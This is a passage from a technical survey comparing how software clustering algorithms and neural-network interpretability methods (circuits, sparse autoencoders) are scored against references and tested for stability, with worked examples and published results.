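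Taking connections into account may not improve the comparison. A variant of MoJo distance from York University weights a move up to twice as heavily if it changes how many connections a unit has inside its group. In experiments, the result was usually the MoJo distance multiplied by a constant.

In *Clustering Similarity Measures for Architecture Recovery of Evolving Software*, Silva, Bittencourt and Calumby tested six measures on four Java programs with reference architectures from developers. They preferred MeCl, a relative of EdgeSim that penalises connections that fall inside a group in one decomposition but not in the other. They chose it mainly because it gave the highest median scores with a good spread. But high scores are weak evidence that a measure is accurate. In the example, MeCl gives 75% to the lump, the pairs and the output partition alike. When the researchers checked which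 measures tracked the compactness of the groups, three others did better than MeCl.

### Subtracting chance agreement

Two unrelated partitions will agree on some pairs by luck. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives the general correction:

adjusted score = (score − expected score) / (maximum score − expected score)

A perfect match still gets 1, and a typical random candidate gets 0. The adjusted Rand index, or ARI, applies this correction to the number of pairs that both decompositions put together. Let S be that number, P the number of pairs together in the candidate and Q the number together in the reference. If the group sizes stay fixed and the units are shuffled at random, the expected value of S is E = P × Q / total pairs. Then

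ARI = (S − E) / ((P + Q)/2 − E)

For the partition into pairs, S is 4, P is 4 and Q is 12, so E is 4 × 12/28, or 1.71. The ARI is (4 − 1.71)/(8 − 1.71), or 0.36. The lump and the singletons both score exactly 0, because shuffling the units cannot change either partition. The output partition scores −0.17, because it shares four pairs with the reference, fewer than the 5.14 expected by chance. Having the right group sizes doesn't raise its score, because the random partitions have the same sizes.

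*Software Architecture Recovery with Information Fusion* found no substantial limitations in ARI. However, *Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices* (2019) proves that correcting a wrongly treated pair always raises ARI, but that ARI fails a stricter version of this requirement.

Variation of information takes a different approach. It is one of the information-based measures discussed in the literature that *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity* (2025) draws on, and it is usually associated with Marina Meilă. If H is the entropy of a partition (the average information needed to identify a unit's group) and I is the information the two partitions share, then

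variation of information = H(candidate) + H(reference) − 2 × I(candidate, reference)

Variation of information is the information needed to work out a unit's group in one partition from its group in the other, summed over both directions. Identical partitions score 0. The lump merges the two reference groups, so finding a unit's reference group from the lump takes one yes-or-no answer, or one bit, and going the other way takes none. The pairs halve each reference group, so finding a unit's pair from its reference group takes one bit, and going the other way takes none. Both candidates therefore score 1 bit, whereas MoJo distance treats merging two groups as worse than halving each of them. Variation of information also has no correction for chance.

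### The same candidates in different orders

| Score | Lump | Pairs | Output partition | Singletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise precision | 43% | 100% | 33% | undefined |
| Pairwise recall | 100% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| MoJo distance to the reference | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| MoJo distance from the reference | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| MoJoFM | 33% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| a2a | 86% | 84% | 89% | 71% |
| Koschke-Eisenbarth recall | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
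| EdgeSim | 75% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0 |
| Variation of information (0 is best) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The a2a measure ranks the output partition first, but ARI ranks it last. MoJoFM and ARI both score the pairs above the lump and the singletons, while the Koschke-Eisenbarth measure gives all three the same score.

Such disagreements also occur in real programs. *Software Architecture Recovery with Information Fusion* scored ten tools on ITK. A tool called ARC, which groups files by the words in them, had the highest MoJoFM score, 76%, but an ARI of 0. Another, WCA-UE, tied for the highest a2a score, 86%, but had an ARI of −0.07. On the software-design program ArchStudio, ACDC scored higher than the paper's own tool, SARIF, on MoJoFM (73% to 67%) but lower on the other four scores. ACDC produced 240 groups and SARIF produced 25, while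 the reference had 57.

All the scores in the table also assume that groups do not contain other groups, so researchers usually flatten a nested decomposition before scoring it. York University describes one method that assigns every unit to the outermost group containing it and another that turns every inner group into a separate group. The same decomposition can therefore become either a few large groups or many small ones. UpMoJo, an extension of MoJo, avoids flattening by adding an operation that moves a unit up one level.

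### Scoring circuits

Partition scores are unsuitable for comparing circuits, even if researchers treat a circuit as a partition into two groups, the edges inside it and those outside. Two random circuits of 200 edges would agree on about 98.8% of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, almost always because neither circuit includes the edge. Jaccard overlap avoids this problem by ignoring edges in neither circuit.

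Some Jaccard overlap still arises by chance. Suppose two circuits each contain k edges drawn at random from N. Each edge in one circuit has a probability of k/N of being in the other, so the circuits share about k²/N edges. Together they contain about 2k − k²/N different edges. Dividing the number shared by this total gives

expected Jaccard overlap ≈ k / (2N − k)

Two circuits of 200 edges chosen at random from GPT-2 small would share 1.2 edges on average, and their expected overlap is about 0.003. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) uses this expected overlap as its baseline. For circuits of 10,000 edges, the expected overlap is 0.18. An observed overlap of 0.2 would therefore be about 65 times chance for the small circuits but barely above chance for the large ones. Correcting for chance gives scores of 0.20 and 0.02, respectively.

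Two decompositions can overlap far more than expected by chance without agreeing closely. Mahale's circuits overlapped about 45 times as much as chance would predict, but their mean overlap was 0.14.

Researchers also have to choose where the random circuits used as a baseline are drawn from. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) compares each pair of circuits with random sets of the same two sizes, which prevents size from distorting the result. But a baseline drawn from the whole network may be too easy to beat. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) produced 330 circuits for one task in GPT-2 small, and only 464 edges appeared in any of them. Two random circuits of 200 edges drawn from those 464 would have an overlap of about 0.27, roughly 90 times what they would have if drawn from the whole network. The whole-network baseline tests whether a method repeatedly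 finds the same region of the network, while the smaller pool tests whether it consistently selects the same edges within that region.

The score also depends on whether components or edges are compared. If one circuit contains the edges A→C and B→D and another contains A→D and B→C, they share all their components and none of their edges. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) therefore treats edge overlap as the stricter measure. Component overlap can also be very high by chance. Mahale found that more than 1,000 edges drawn at random from GPT-2 small touch all 156 of its attention heads and MLP blocks, so two random circuits of 2,000 edges would have a component overlap of 1 and an edge overlap of about 0.03.

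Jaccard overlap also penalises differences in size. If a 200-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 1,000-edge circuit, their overlap is 0.2, the same as for two 600-edge circuits that share 200 edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore also measure containment in each direction, meaning the share of one circuit's edges that the other includes. In the nested example, the larger circuit includes 100% of the smaller one's edges, and the smaller includes 20% of the larger one's. When one circuit is the reference, these two numbers are recall and precision for edges.

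None of these counts shows whether two circuits behave alike. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports an overlap of 0.46 between two circuits found on different wordings of the same task. On the second wording, the first circuit was 54 percentage points less faithful than the second. On the first wording, the second circuit was only 12 points less faithful than the first. A single symmetric score cannot represent this difference between the two directions.

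Comparisons of behaviour need a correction for chance too. The results of Mahale's circuits matched, right or wrong, on about 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects this figure for chance, was only 0.015. The circuits were right on similar proportions of the examples, but their results matched hardly more often than chance would predict.

### Was the reference right?

An agreement score does not test whether the reference is correct. In the eight-unit example, using the output partition as the reference and scoring the input partition against it would give the same ARI of −0.17 and the same MoJoFM score of 33%. We could not tell from these scores which partition was wrong, or whether each suited a different purpose. Shtern and Tzerpos (2010), in *On the Comparability of Software Clustering Algorithms*, argue that there are many equally valid ways to decompose a program, so scoring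 every algorithm against one of them can bias the results.

Lutellier and colleagues hoped to reduce this risk by using several measures, including one that needs no reference. Using several measures protects against the quirks of any one formula, but MoJoFM, a2a and c2c coverage all used the same reference, so a mistake in it could distort all three scores. They also accept that scores alone cannot show whether an architecture with an a2a score of 90% is good enough for maintenance work, and they planned to test this by giving engineers real tasks.

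Scoring a decomposition against a human reference can count a sensible grouping as an error. *Software Architecture Recovery with Information Fusion* gives an example from a camera program whose published diagram separates the side that supplies images from the side that receives them. The human reference followed that diagram and divided 26 data-processing files into supplier, receiver and common modules. The paper's method, SARIF, kept the files together, which lowered its score. Both sides shared 22 of the 26 files, and the paper argues that SARIF's grouping was more reasonable than the reference. SARIF's developers have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but checking it would require someone to examine the files, because every score counted the difference as SARIF's mistake.

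## Does a decomposition that survives small changes deserve more trust?

Researchers who have no reference decomposition can still test a method's stability by changing its input slightly, running it again, and checking how much the result changes. Instability is usually a bad sign. If fixing one bug in a program completely changes the architecture that a method recovers, the first architecture probably depended heavily on chance. It is less clear what to conclude when the result stays the same.

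### Six years of five programs

According to Wu and colleagues, Tzerpos and Holt tested several clustering algorithms in 2000 by making random changes to an example program and clustering each altered version. They counted a result as good if its MoJo distance from the original clustering was at most 1% of the number of files. In a program of 900 files, that allows a total of nine moves and joins. An algorithm's stability was the proportion of its results that were good.

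Wu and colleagues thought the 1% limit was too optimistic for real software. They also objected that real changes are rarely random and that most programs keep growing. So they used the actual history of five open-source programs between 1999 and 2004, with 70 to 73 monthly versions of each. The versions ranged from 21 to 3,266 source files.

They ran six algorithms on every version. Four of these start with each file in its own group and repeatedly merge the two most similar groups until they reach a cut-off of 0.75 or 0.90. A higher cut-off leaves fewer groups. Single linkage (SL75 and SL90) measures the similarity of two groups by their most similar pair of files, while complete linkage (CL75 and CL90) uses their least similar pair. The other two algorithms were ACDC and Bunch, which makes partly random changes to a partition to find one with a higher quality score.

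Wu and colleagues judged the results on three criteria:

- Stability was the MoJo distance from one month's partition to the next. An algorithm earned a "high" grade if the distance was below 10% of the number of files in at least 80% of the monthly steps, and "medium" if it was below 30%.
- Authoritativeness was the MoJo distance to a reference generated from the program's directories, with more lenient limits of 20% and 50%.
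- Extremity depended on the share of files in groups of fewer than 5 or more than 100 files.

The table gives each algorithm's grade, with its rank among the six in brackets.

| Algorithm | Stability | Authoritativeness | Avoidance of extreme sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL90 | high (1) | low (6) | low (6) |
| SL75 | high (2) | low (5) | low (5) |
| ACDC (software) | high (3) | low (4) | low (4) |
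| CL75 | medium (4) | low (2) | low (3) |
| CL90 | medium (5) | low (1) | medium (2) |
| Bunch | low (6) | low (3) | high (1) |

The ranking for stability is the exact reverse of the ranking for group sizes. Single linkage needs only one similar pair of files to merge two groups, so a large group tends to absorb its neighbours one after another. In one version of PostgreSQL, SL90 put 934 files in a single group and left 13 files on their own. Across programs, its largest group held between 79.8% and 98.7% of the files. The next month's version would produce nearly the same huge group, so few files would change groups. Wu and colleagues regard such a result as equivalent to no clustering.

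Bunch came last for stability partly because it is randomized and can return different partitions of the same graph. The monthly comparison mixed this noise with the effect of real changes to the program. Running Bunch several times on each version would have separated the two.

ACDC's high grade also needs qualifying, because a method can be stable under ordinary monthly changes and still depend heavily on one file. When Wu and colleagues removed the file utility.c from PostgreSQL's graph, ACDC's largest group shrank by about half. The algorithm had treated that file as a dominator and gathered many others around it.

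Requiring sensible group sizes as well as stability would rule out SL90, but York University's *Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* points out that these two criteria can only identify bad decompositions. For instance, an algorithm could use a fixed rule to convert each file's name into a number from 1 to 20, then group the files by number. In a program of 900 files, the groups would average 45 files and no file would change groups unless someone renamed it, but the grouping would not help a developer understand the program.

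### Stable with the wrong number of groups

Even an algorithm that looks for real structure can be stable and wrong. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) studies algorithms that choose the partition with the best value of some objective. For example, k-means places k centres to minimise the average squared distance from each data point to its nearest centre. An algorithm is stable if the expected distance between its clusterings of two independent samples from the same source shrinks to zero as the samples grow. That distance could be, for example, the probability that two random points are together in one clustering and apart in the other.

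Ben-David and colleagues proved that a clustering algorithm that optimizes an objective is stable if the objective has a single best solution and larger samples bring the algorithm closer to the best possible value. With enough data, the clustering of each sample comes close to the best solution for the full distribution, so clusterings of different samples are close to each other. The proof doesn't require k to be the right number of groups. They also proved that the algorithm is unstable when a symmetry in the data produces several equally good solutions.

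Points spread evenly between 0 and 1 have no groups at all, yet k-means is stable on them for every k, because cutting the line into k equal pieces is always the single best solution. Another of their examples has half the points spread evenly from 0 to 4 and the other half from 12 to 16. There are clearly two groups. If a researcher asks for three, k-means has to split one of them. An interval of length 4 has an average squared distance of 4/3 with one centre and 1/3 with two. If the left interval contains a proportion w of the points, then

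cost of splitting the right interval = w × 4/3 + (1 − w) × 1/3 = 1/3 + w

cost of splitting the left interval = w × 1/3 + (1 − w) × 4/3 = 1/3 + (1 − w)

When w is exactly 0.5, splitting either interval gives a loss of 0.833, and the choice depends on the sample. Moving 1% of the points lowers w to 0.49. Splitting the right interval then gives a loss of 0.823 and splitting the left gives 0.843, so with enough data the algorithm always splits the right interval, and its answer is stable but still wrong.

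Similar results hold for spectral clustering, which Filan and colleagues used to partition neural networks. In the eight-unit network from earlier, the input and output partitions tie with an n-cut of 0.5. If the two connections that cross the input partition had weights of 0.99 instead of 1, the input partition's n-cut would fall to 0.496 and the output partition's would rise to 0.501. A method that always finds the lowest n-cut would then return the input partition every time, even though the output partition would describe the units' effects almost exactly as well as before.

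*Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) later gave a less discouraging account. The theorem assumes that the algorithm always finds the best solution, but real k-means often gets stuck in one that is only locally best, and which one it reaches depends on where the centres start. Suppose the data has two well-separated groups and the researcher asks for three. If two centres start in one group and one in the other, they tend to stay there. About half the runs will then split the first group and half the second, and this instability correctly indicates that three groups are too many. The proof so far covers only a simple one-dimensional case.

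Asking for too few groups may still give a result that looks stable, because the boundaries tend to fall in the gaps between the true groups, where few points can change sides. Von Luxburg would discard completely unstable solutions, but doubts that the most stable one is always the best.

The size of the change also matters, because a very small change leaves every algorithm's result the same, while a very large one destroys the structure the algorithm is supposed to find. Instability also rises with the number of groups the algorithm looks for, even when the data has no groups, so a raw stability score should be compared with the score for data that has no structure.

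We can therefore use stability to reject a decomposition but not to confirm one. If a clustering algorithm could return either partition of the original eight-unit ring, that would be a good reason to doubt that either is the only right one, but each would still be useful for its own purpose.

### What can change when researchers decompose a network again?

With neural networks, "small changes" can mean several things, and a different result does not always count against the method.

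| What changes | What stays the same | What a different result could mean |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts, drawn again from the same source | The network, the task and the method | There were too few prompts to average out the differences between them |
| The wording of the prompts | The network, the method and, to a human reader, the task | The network handles the wordings differently |
| The random seed of the decomposition method | The network and the data | The method has several solutions of similar quality |
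| The random seed of the network's own training | The architecture and the training data | The two networks are organised differently |

A retrained network has different weights from the original, so a method may decompose both correctly and still give different results, just as two teams may write programs with different architectures to the same specification. Matching decompositions may reveal something about what training tends to produce, but researchers need to keep the network fixed to measure how reliable the method is.

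### Drawing the prompts again

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first released in October 2025, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured how much circuits change. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were indirect object identification, completing a date with a later year, and subject-verb agreement (choosing between forms such as "likes" and "like").

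Méloux and colleagues produced 100 versions of each dataset by bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. They also generated fresh datasets and paraphrased the prompts. The average Jaccard overlap between circuits was 0.56 for the bootstrap, 0.79 for fresh datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. These averages cover different sets of experiments, because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. On the five combinations of model and task that had all three tests, the averages were 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

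The low bootstrap figure is puzzling because a bootstrap imitates drawing a fresh sample of the same size, so bootstrapping and fresh sampling should produce similar variation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust. But the datasets may have differed in another way, such as size. For indirect object identification in the base version of Llama, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model's answer on 66% of examples, compared with 15% for circuits from fresh datasets.

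Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of their eight combinations of task and model, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small reached that minimum, and every bootstrap sample gave the same circuit. Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small scored 0.67. A fixed minimum is harder for small circuits to reach. Two seven-edge circuits that differ by one edge share six of eight distinct edges, so their overlap is only 0.75. Some of the Llama circuits had fewer than ten edges.

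### Noisy estimates and real variation

An edge's score might change from one prompt to another because the method estimates the edge's effect badly, or because the edge actually matters more for some prompts than for others.

To separate real variation from approximation noise, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of patching every edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean, so the real effect varies considerably across prompts. When they estimated the same effects with edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean because the approximation added noise.

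Averaging over prompts reduces both kinds of fluctuation. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, it is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the two are equal. Either error can still move a borderline edge across the circuit's inclusion cut-off. With 10,000 prompts, the errors fall to 0.5% and 1%, and the circuit should change much less. But the edge's effect still varies just as much from prompt to prompt, so the average may describe few of the prompts well.

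### A less noisy score

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tried to improve the estimates. Their method, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps, as EAP-IG does. But instead of multiplying the total change in activation by the average gradient, it multiplies the two step by step:

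CEAP score = sum over all steps of (change in activation during the step × gradient at that step)

The difference matters when an activation changes quickly at some points and slowly at others. An example adapted from their proof has two edges and three steps. The activation on edge A rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, while the gradient is 1, 0 and 1. Edge A's true effect on the output is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 0.67, which is also its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 1.11. The activation on edge B rises by 1 in each step with a constant gradient of 1/3, so its true effect and both its scores are 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks A above B, although B has the larger effect.

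Wu, Tonin and Cevher proved that when edges' contributions to the output simply add up, CEAP always ranks the edges correctly, while EAP-IG can rank them wrongly. Contributions in a real network also combine in more complicated ways, so the proof does not guarantee that CEAP ranks a real network's edges correctly.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher tested CEAP on four models and the same three tasks. From about 10,000 prompts for each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more. They also checked faithfulness, because a method could get a perfect overlap score by choosing the same circuit for every task, much as SL90 was stable because it put nearly every file in one group. CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's, though not consistently better, so the improvement in stability seems real.

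### Different wordings, different circuits

A better estimate cannot make circuits match if the network really uses different ones. To look for such differences, Wu, Tonin and Cevher used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. The prompts were all for the same task but followed different templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for words, such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]".

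For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two clear groups. Circuits for prompts in the same group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. If random noise in the scores explained all the differences, circuits within a group should have disagreed too. Circuits also differed between templates on the other tasks and in the model Pythia-160M.

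Wu, Tonin and Cevher also swapped the circuits of two prompts, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". The two circuits had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.126, about eleven times what chance would give, yet they were not interchangeable. The score was the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones. On the second prompt, the full model scored 0.12 and the prompt's own circuit scored 0.07. The first prompt's circuit scored −0.22, which means it gave the wrong forms more probability than the right ones. This is only one pair of prompts, but it shows that a circuit from one sentence can have the opposite of the intended effect on another.

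This can be consistent with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts, because they averaged the scores over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit. If half the prompts in a dataset use one circuit and half use another, every large sample will contain about the same mixture. The method will then keep returning the same blend of the two circuits, even if no single prompt uses that blend. Méloux and colleagues also didn't paraphrase the task for which the two groups of templates were most distinct.

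Wu, Tonin and Cevher suggest that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can express the task in countless ways. A circuit found on a few templates may fail on the next one, but the number of distinct circuits may still be limited. Across the thirty templates in their subject-verb dataset, the circuits in GPT-2 small fell into only two clearly separate groups. It would be useful to know how quickly new groups appear as researchers add templates.

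One study tested whether sparse training, which forces most of a network's weights to be zero, makes a model reuse one circuit for every template. For a coding task about closing quotation marks, the average overlap between circuits for different templates was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in an ordinary model with a similar test loss. For a task about "else" and "elif", it was 0.39 in both. Among the sparse models, this overlap rose as the number of nonzero weights fell, but so did the overlap between circuits for different tasks. The models may have been using the same few components for everything.

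### When the score is unstable

Sometimes the measure of a circuit's quality varies more than the circuit's behaviour does. Wu, Tonin and Cevher use a score called unfaithfulness. They record how much the output changes between the corrupted and clean prompts, both for the full model and for the circuit, and calculate

unfaithfulness = |1 − change for the circuit / change for the full model|

A circuit's unfaithfulness is the gap between the change in its output and the change in the full model's output, divided by the full model's change, so a perfect circuit scores 0. On one prompt, a circuit of 31 edges scored 0.27, but a larger circuit scored about 80. Such extreme scores usually occurred when the full model's output hardly changed, because the gap was then divided by a tiny number. For example, if the output changes by 0.01 for the model and 0.21 for the circuit, the unfaithfulness is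 20. If the changes are 0.50 and 0.30, the gap is the same, but the unfaithfulness is only 0.4.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher therefore recommend adding up the changes over all prompts before dividing. This stops a few prompts with tiny denominators from dominating the result, but it also hides any prompts on which the circuit really fails.

### New seeds for the same network

Sparse autoencoders allow a cleaner test of the method, since researchers can keep both the network and the data fixed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched features between the two autoencoders to maximize average similarity, once using the direction each feature reads from and once using the direction it writes to. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same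 partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

By this standard, the autoencoders shared 42% of their features in Pythia-160M and only 30% in the larger Llama 3 8B. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger autoencoders shared a smaller fraction of their features. Many unshared features were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up a network's activity rather than a complete list of the features the network uses.

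In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% recurred in no more than 5%. They used a looser matching rule and smaller autoencoders than Paulo and Belrose, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable. With far more training data, the proportion of unstable features levelled off at about 8%, so insufficient training does not fully explain the instability.

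Each unstable feature had little effect on its own. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing some stable features with removing four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for the unstable features' lower activity. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to both the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity and the model's predictions.

The directions of individual unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data whose true features they knew. In a 32-dimensional space, they gave 80 features general directions and confined another 20 to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run could describe the same plane with different axes. Comparing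 the runs feature by feature would miss this agreement, but comparing the planes would reveal it. The experiment shows one way unstable features can arise, but it does not prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way.

Gerasimov and colleagues also ran their test on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Most features no longer recurred across seeds, but automatically generated explanations of them could still score well. In this case, the stability test revealed a failure that someone relying on plausible explanations would have missed.

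More stable decompositions can be less accurate. The most stable type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it accounted for 83% of the variation in the network's activity, compared with 89% for the main type at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of this loss by pooling features from several runs, keeping those that recurred most often and briefly training the resulting autoencoder. But because they chose features that recurred, the new set's stability is not independent evidence that the network uses them.

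## Why do clustering algorithms disagree about the same program?

Two deterministic clustering algorithms can divide the same version of a program differently. Often neither division is wrong, because the algorithms define a module differently and a program can contain good modules of several kinds at once.

### What each algorithm counts as a module

ACDC, a software clustering algorithm, groups each dominator with the files that can be reached only through it. According to York University, it first sets aside files that more than 20 others depend on, which it treats as a support library, and files that depend on more than 20 others, which it treats as dispatchers. It then searches the remaining files for dominators, starting with those that have the fewest outgoing dependencies. It repeats the search with the set-aside files included, then assigns the leftover files.

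Bunch tries to keep dependencies inside groups. It gives each partition a score called modularization quality and searches for the partition with the highest score. In one version of the score, TurboMQ, which Lutellier and colleagues use to judge results without a reference,

group's score = dependencies inside the group / (dependencies inside + half of those crossing its boundary)

and the scores of all the groups are added together.

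The Weighted Combined Algorithm (WCA) and LIMBO build groups from the bottom up and describe each file by a list of features, here the files it depends on. Like single and complete linkage, WCA repeatedly merges the two most similar groups, but it recalculates the merged group's features each time and stops at the number of groups the user asked for. LIMBO chooses the merges that lose the least information about those features.

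Architecture Recovery using Concerns (ARC) reads the names and comments in the code and ignores dependencies. It applies a topic model, which infers themes from words that tend to occur together, and then groups files with similar themes.

### Four places for one file

A made-up accounting program shows how these definitions come apart.

| File | Depends on |
|---|---|
| invoice_screen | invoice_total, invoice_print |
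| invoice_total | tax, currency |
| invoice_print | nothing |
| payroll_screen | payroll_total, tax, currency |
| payroll_total | tax, currency |
| tax | currency |
| currency | nothing |

Where does invoice_total belong?

- By ACDC's main rule, it belongs with invoice_screen, because that is the only file that leads to it. Tax and currency have no dominator, and they go to the payroll group, which depends on them more.
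- Bunch would rather move invoice_total in with tax, currency and the payroll files. ACDC's two groups have a TurboMQ of 2/3 + 6/7, or 1.52. After the move, only one dependency crosses between the groups instead of two, and the score rises to 2/3 + 8/8.5, or 1.61.
- WCA and LIMBO would merge invoice_total with payroll_total, because the two depend on exactly the same files. It doesn't matter that neither uses the other.
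- ARC would put it with whichever files share its vocabulary. If its comments are about customers and due dates, that is probably invoice_print.

Each answer is correct by its own definition, but the answers depend on different features of the program. If payroll_screen made a single call to invoice_total, invoice_screen would no longer dominate invoice_total. If a programmer rewrote the comments, ARC might move the file even though the program would run exactly as before. Shtern and Tzerpos say that a program can have several valid decompositions because clustering can have different objectives. Methods for neural networks differ in a similar way. Filan and colleagues group units that are strongly connected, as Bunch does with files, while Lange and colleagues group units that behave alike.

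Developers don't always follow any one of these definitions either. In *Graph Representation Learning for Software Architecture Recovery*, Jabeen, Ericsson and colleagues measured the share of dependencies that stay inside a module in four reference decompositions. It was 61% for the command shell Bash but only 29% for the program TeamMates. An algorithm that keeps most dependencies inside groups would probably do badly on TeamMates, because the experts who made that reference grouped the code by some other criterion.

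### One objective, several answers

Two algorithms with the same objective can still disagree, because neither can check every partition. Five files have 52 possible partitions, ten have 115,975, and twenty have about 52 trillion. York University's *Software Clustering* (2007), which gives these counts, advises against exhaustive search for more than 15 files.

Bunch therefore uses shortcuts such as hill climbing, which starts with some partition and repeatedly makes a small change that improves the score. One version, NAHC, takes the first improvement it finds. Another, SAHC, examines all the neighbouring partitions and takes the best. Both stop when no small change improves the score, so the result may score much lower than the best possible partition.

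The choice of search method can greatly affect the result. When Lutellier and colleagues ran NAHC and SAHC on the Chromium browser with the same dependencies, NAHC scored 31 on MoJoFM against the reference and SAHC scored 71, although SAHC had not finished after 24 hours. On Bash, NAHC scored 43 and SAHC scored 52. So a difference between two algorithms may reflect different ideas of a module, or only that one search got stuck.

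### Rankings that contradict one another

Published rankings of clustering algorithms form a cycle, which suggests that no one algorithm is simply better than the rest. In work by Maqbool and Babri that Lutellier and colleagues cite, WCA did better than complete linkage, another bottom-up method. In the study of monthly versions by Wu and colleagues, complete linkage matched the references better than ACDC. But in *A comparative analysis of software architecture recovery techniques* by Garcia, Ivkovic and Medvidovic (2013), ACDC did better than WCA.

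Lutellier and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree because they used different measures. The studies also used different programs and references, so the circle doesn't prove that any individual comparison was wrong.

The 2013 comparison tested six techniques against eight architectures that people had carefully verified. ARC and ACDC routinely outperformed the others, but Garcia and colleagues wrote that even the best technique had "surprisingly low accuracy".

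Lutellier and colleagues then tested nine variants of the same six techniques on five programs with certified references. They added two simple baselines, the program's directory tree and k-means, a general-purpose algorithm that here grouped files with similar lists of dependencies. The table gives average MoJoFM scores for most of the methods, using dependencies based on the functions and variables that files actually use.

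| Method | Bash | Chromium | ITK | ArchStudio | Hadoop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC (software) | 57 | 70 | 55 | 77 | 41 |
| Bunch, SAHC | 52 | 71 (unfinished) | 46 | 53 | 28 |
| Bunch, NAHC | 43 | 31 | 36 | 49 | 24 |
| WCA (one of two variants) | 24 | 23 | 31 | 32 | 15 |
| LIMBO | 27 | 23 | 31 | 24 | 14 |
| ARC | 43 | 54 | 24 | 56 | 35 |
| k-means | 55 | 42 | 42 | 39 | 29 |
| Directory tree | 57 | 69 | 59 | 88 | 63 |

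Lutellier and colleagues conclude that ACDC was the only specialised algorithm they tested that consistently equalled or beat k-means, a generic method. Their statistical tests pool all the programs and kinds of dependency, so there may be exceptions in individual cases. The tests also left out ARC because it doesn't use dependencies. WCA and LIMBO generally did worse than k-means, and Bunch beat it only on some measures.

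The directory tree matches or beats every algorithm in the table on four programs when scored by MoJoFM, and comes within two points on the fifth. The algorithms compare better on other measures. On Bash, for example, ACDC has an a2a score of 80 and the directory tree has 64. But the tree won by nearly every measure on ArchStudio and Hadoop, so someone who wanted the developers' modules in those programs would have done better to look at the folders.

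### When the input changes, so does the winner

An algorithm sees only the dependencies that someone has extracted for it. Lutellier and colleagues gave the algorithms five kinds of dependency for Bash and report that MoJoFM would pick a different best technique in four of the five cases. Their published averages, with k-means included, show how close the contest was:

- With dependencies based on which files include which others, k-means led with 59.
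- With all the functions and variables that files use, ACDC led with 57.
- With indirect dependencies added (if A needs B and B needs C, then A needs C), k-means led with 49.
- With function calls alone, ACDC and Bunch's NAHC tied on 49.
- With function calls and global variables, ACDC led with 50.

A larger reversal occurred on Chromium when the researchers grouped its files into the modules named in the build files before clustering them. LIMBO's score rose from 23 to 79 and WCA's from 23 to 76, while ACDC's fell from 70 to 62. A developer would therefore have chosen ACDC over LIMBO based on the file-level results, but LIMBO over ACDC based on the module-level results.

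Lutellier and colleagues expected build information to help because developers write it and it may reflect how they see the program. For Chromium, though, the researchers drafted the reference from the same build files, so some of the improvement may also come from giving the algorithms part of the answer.

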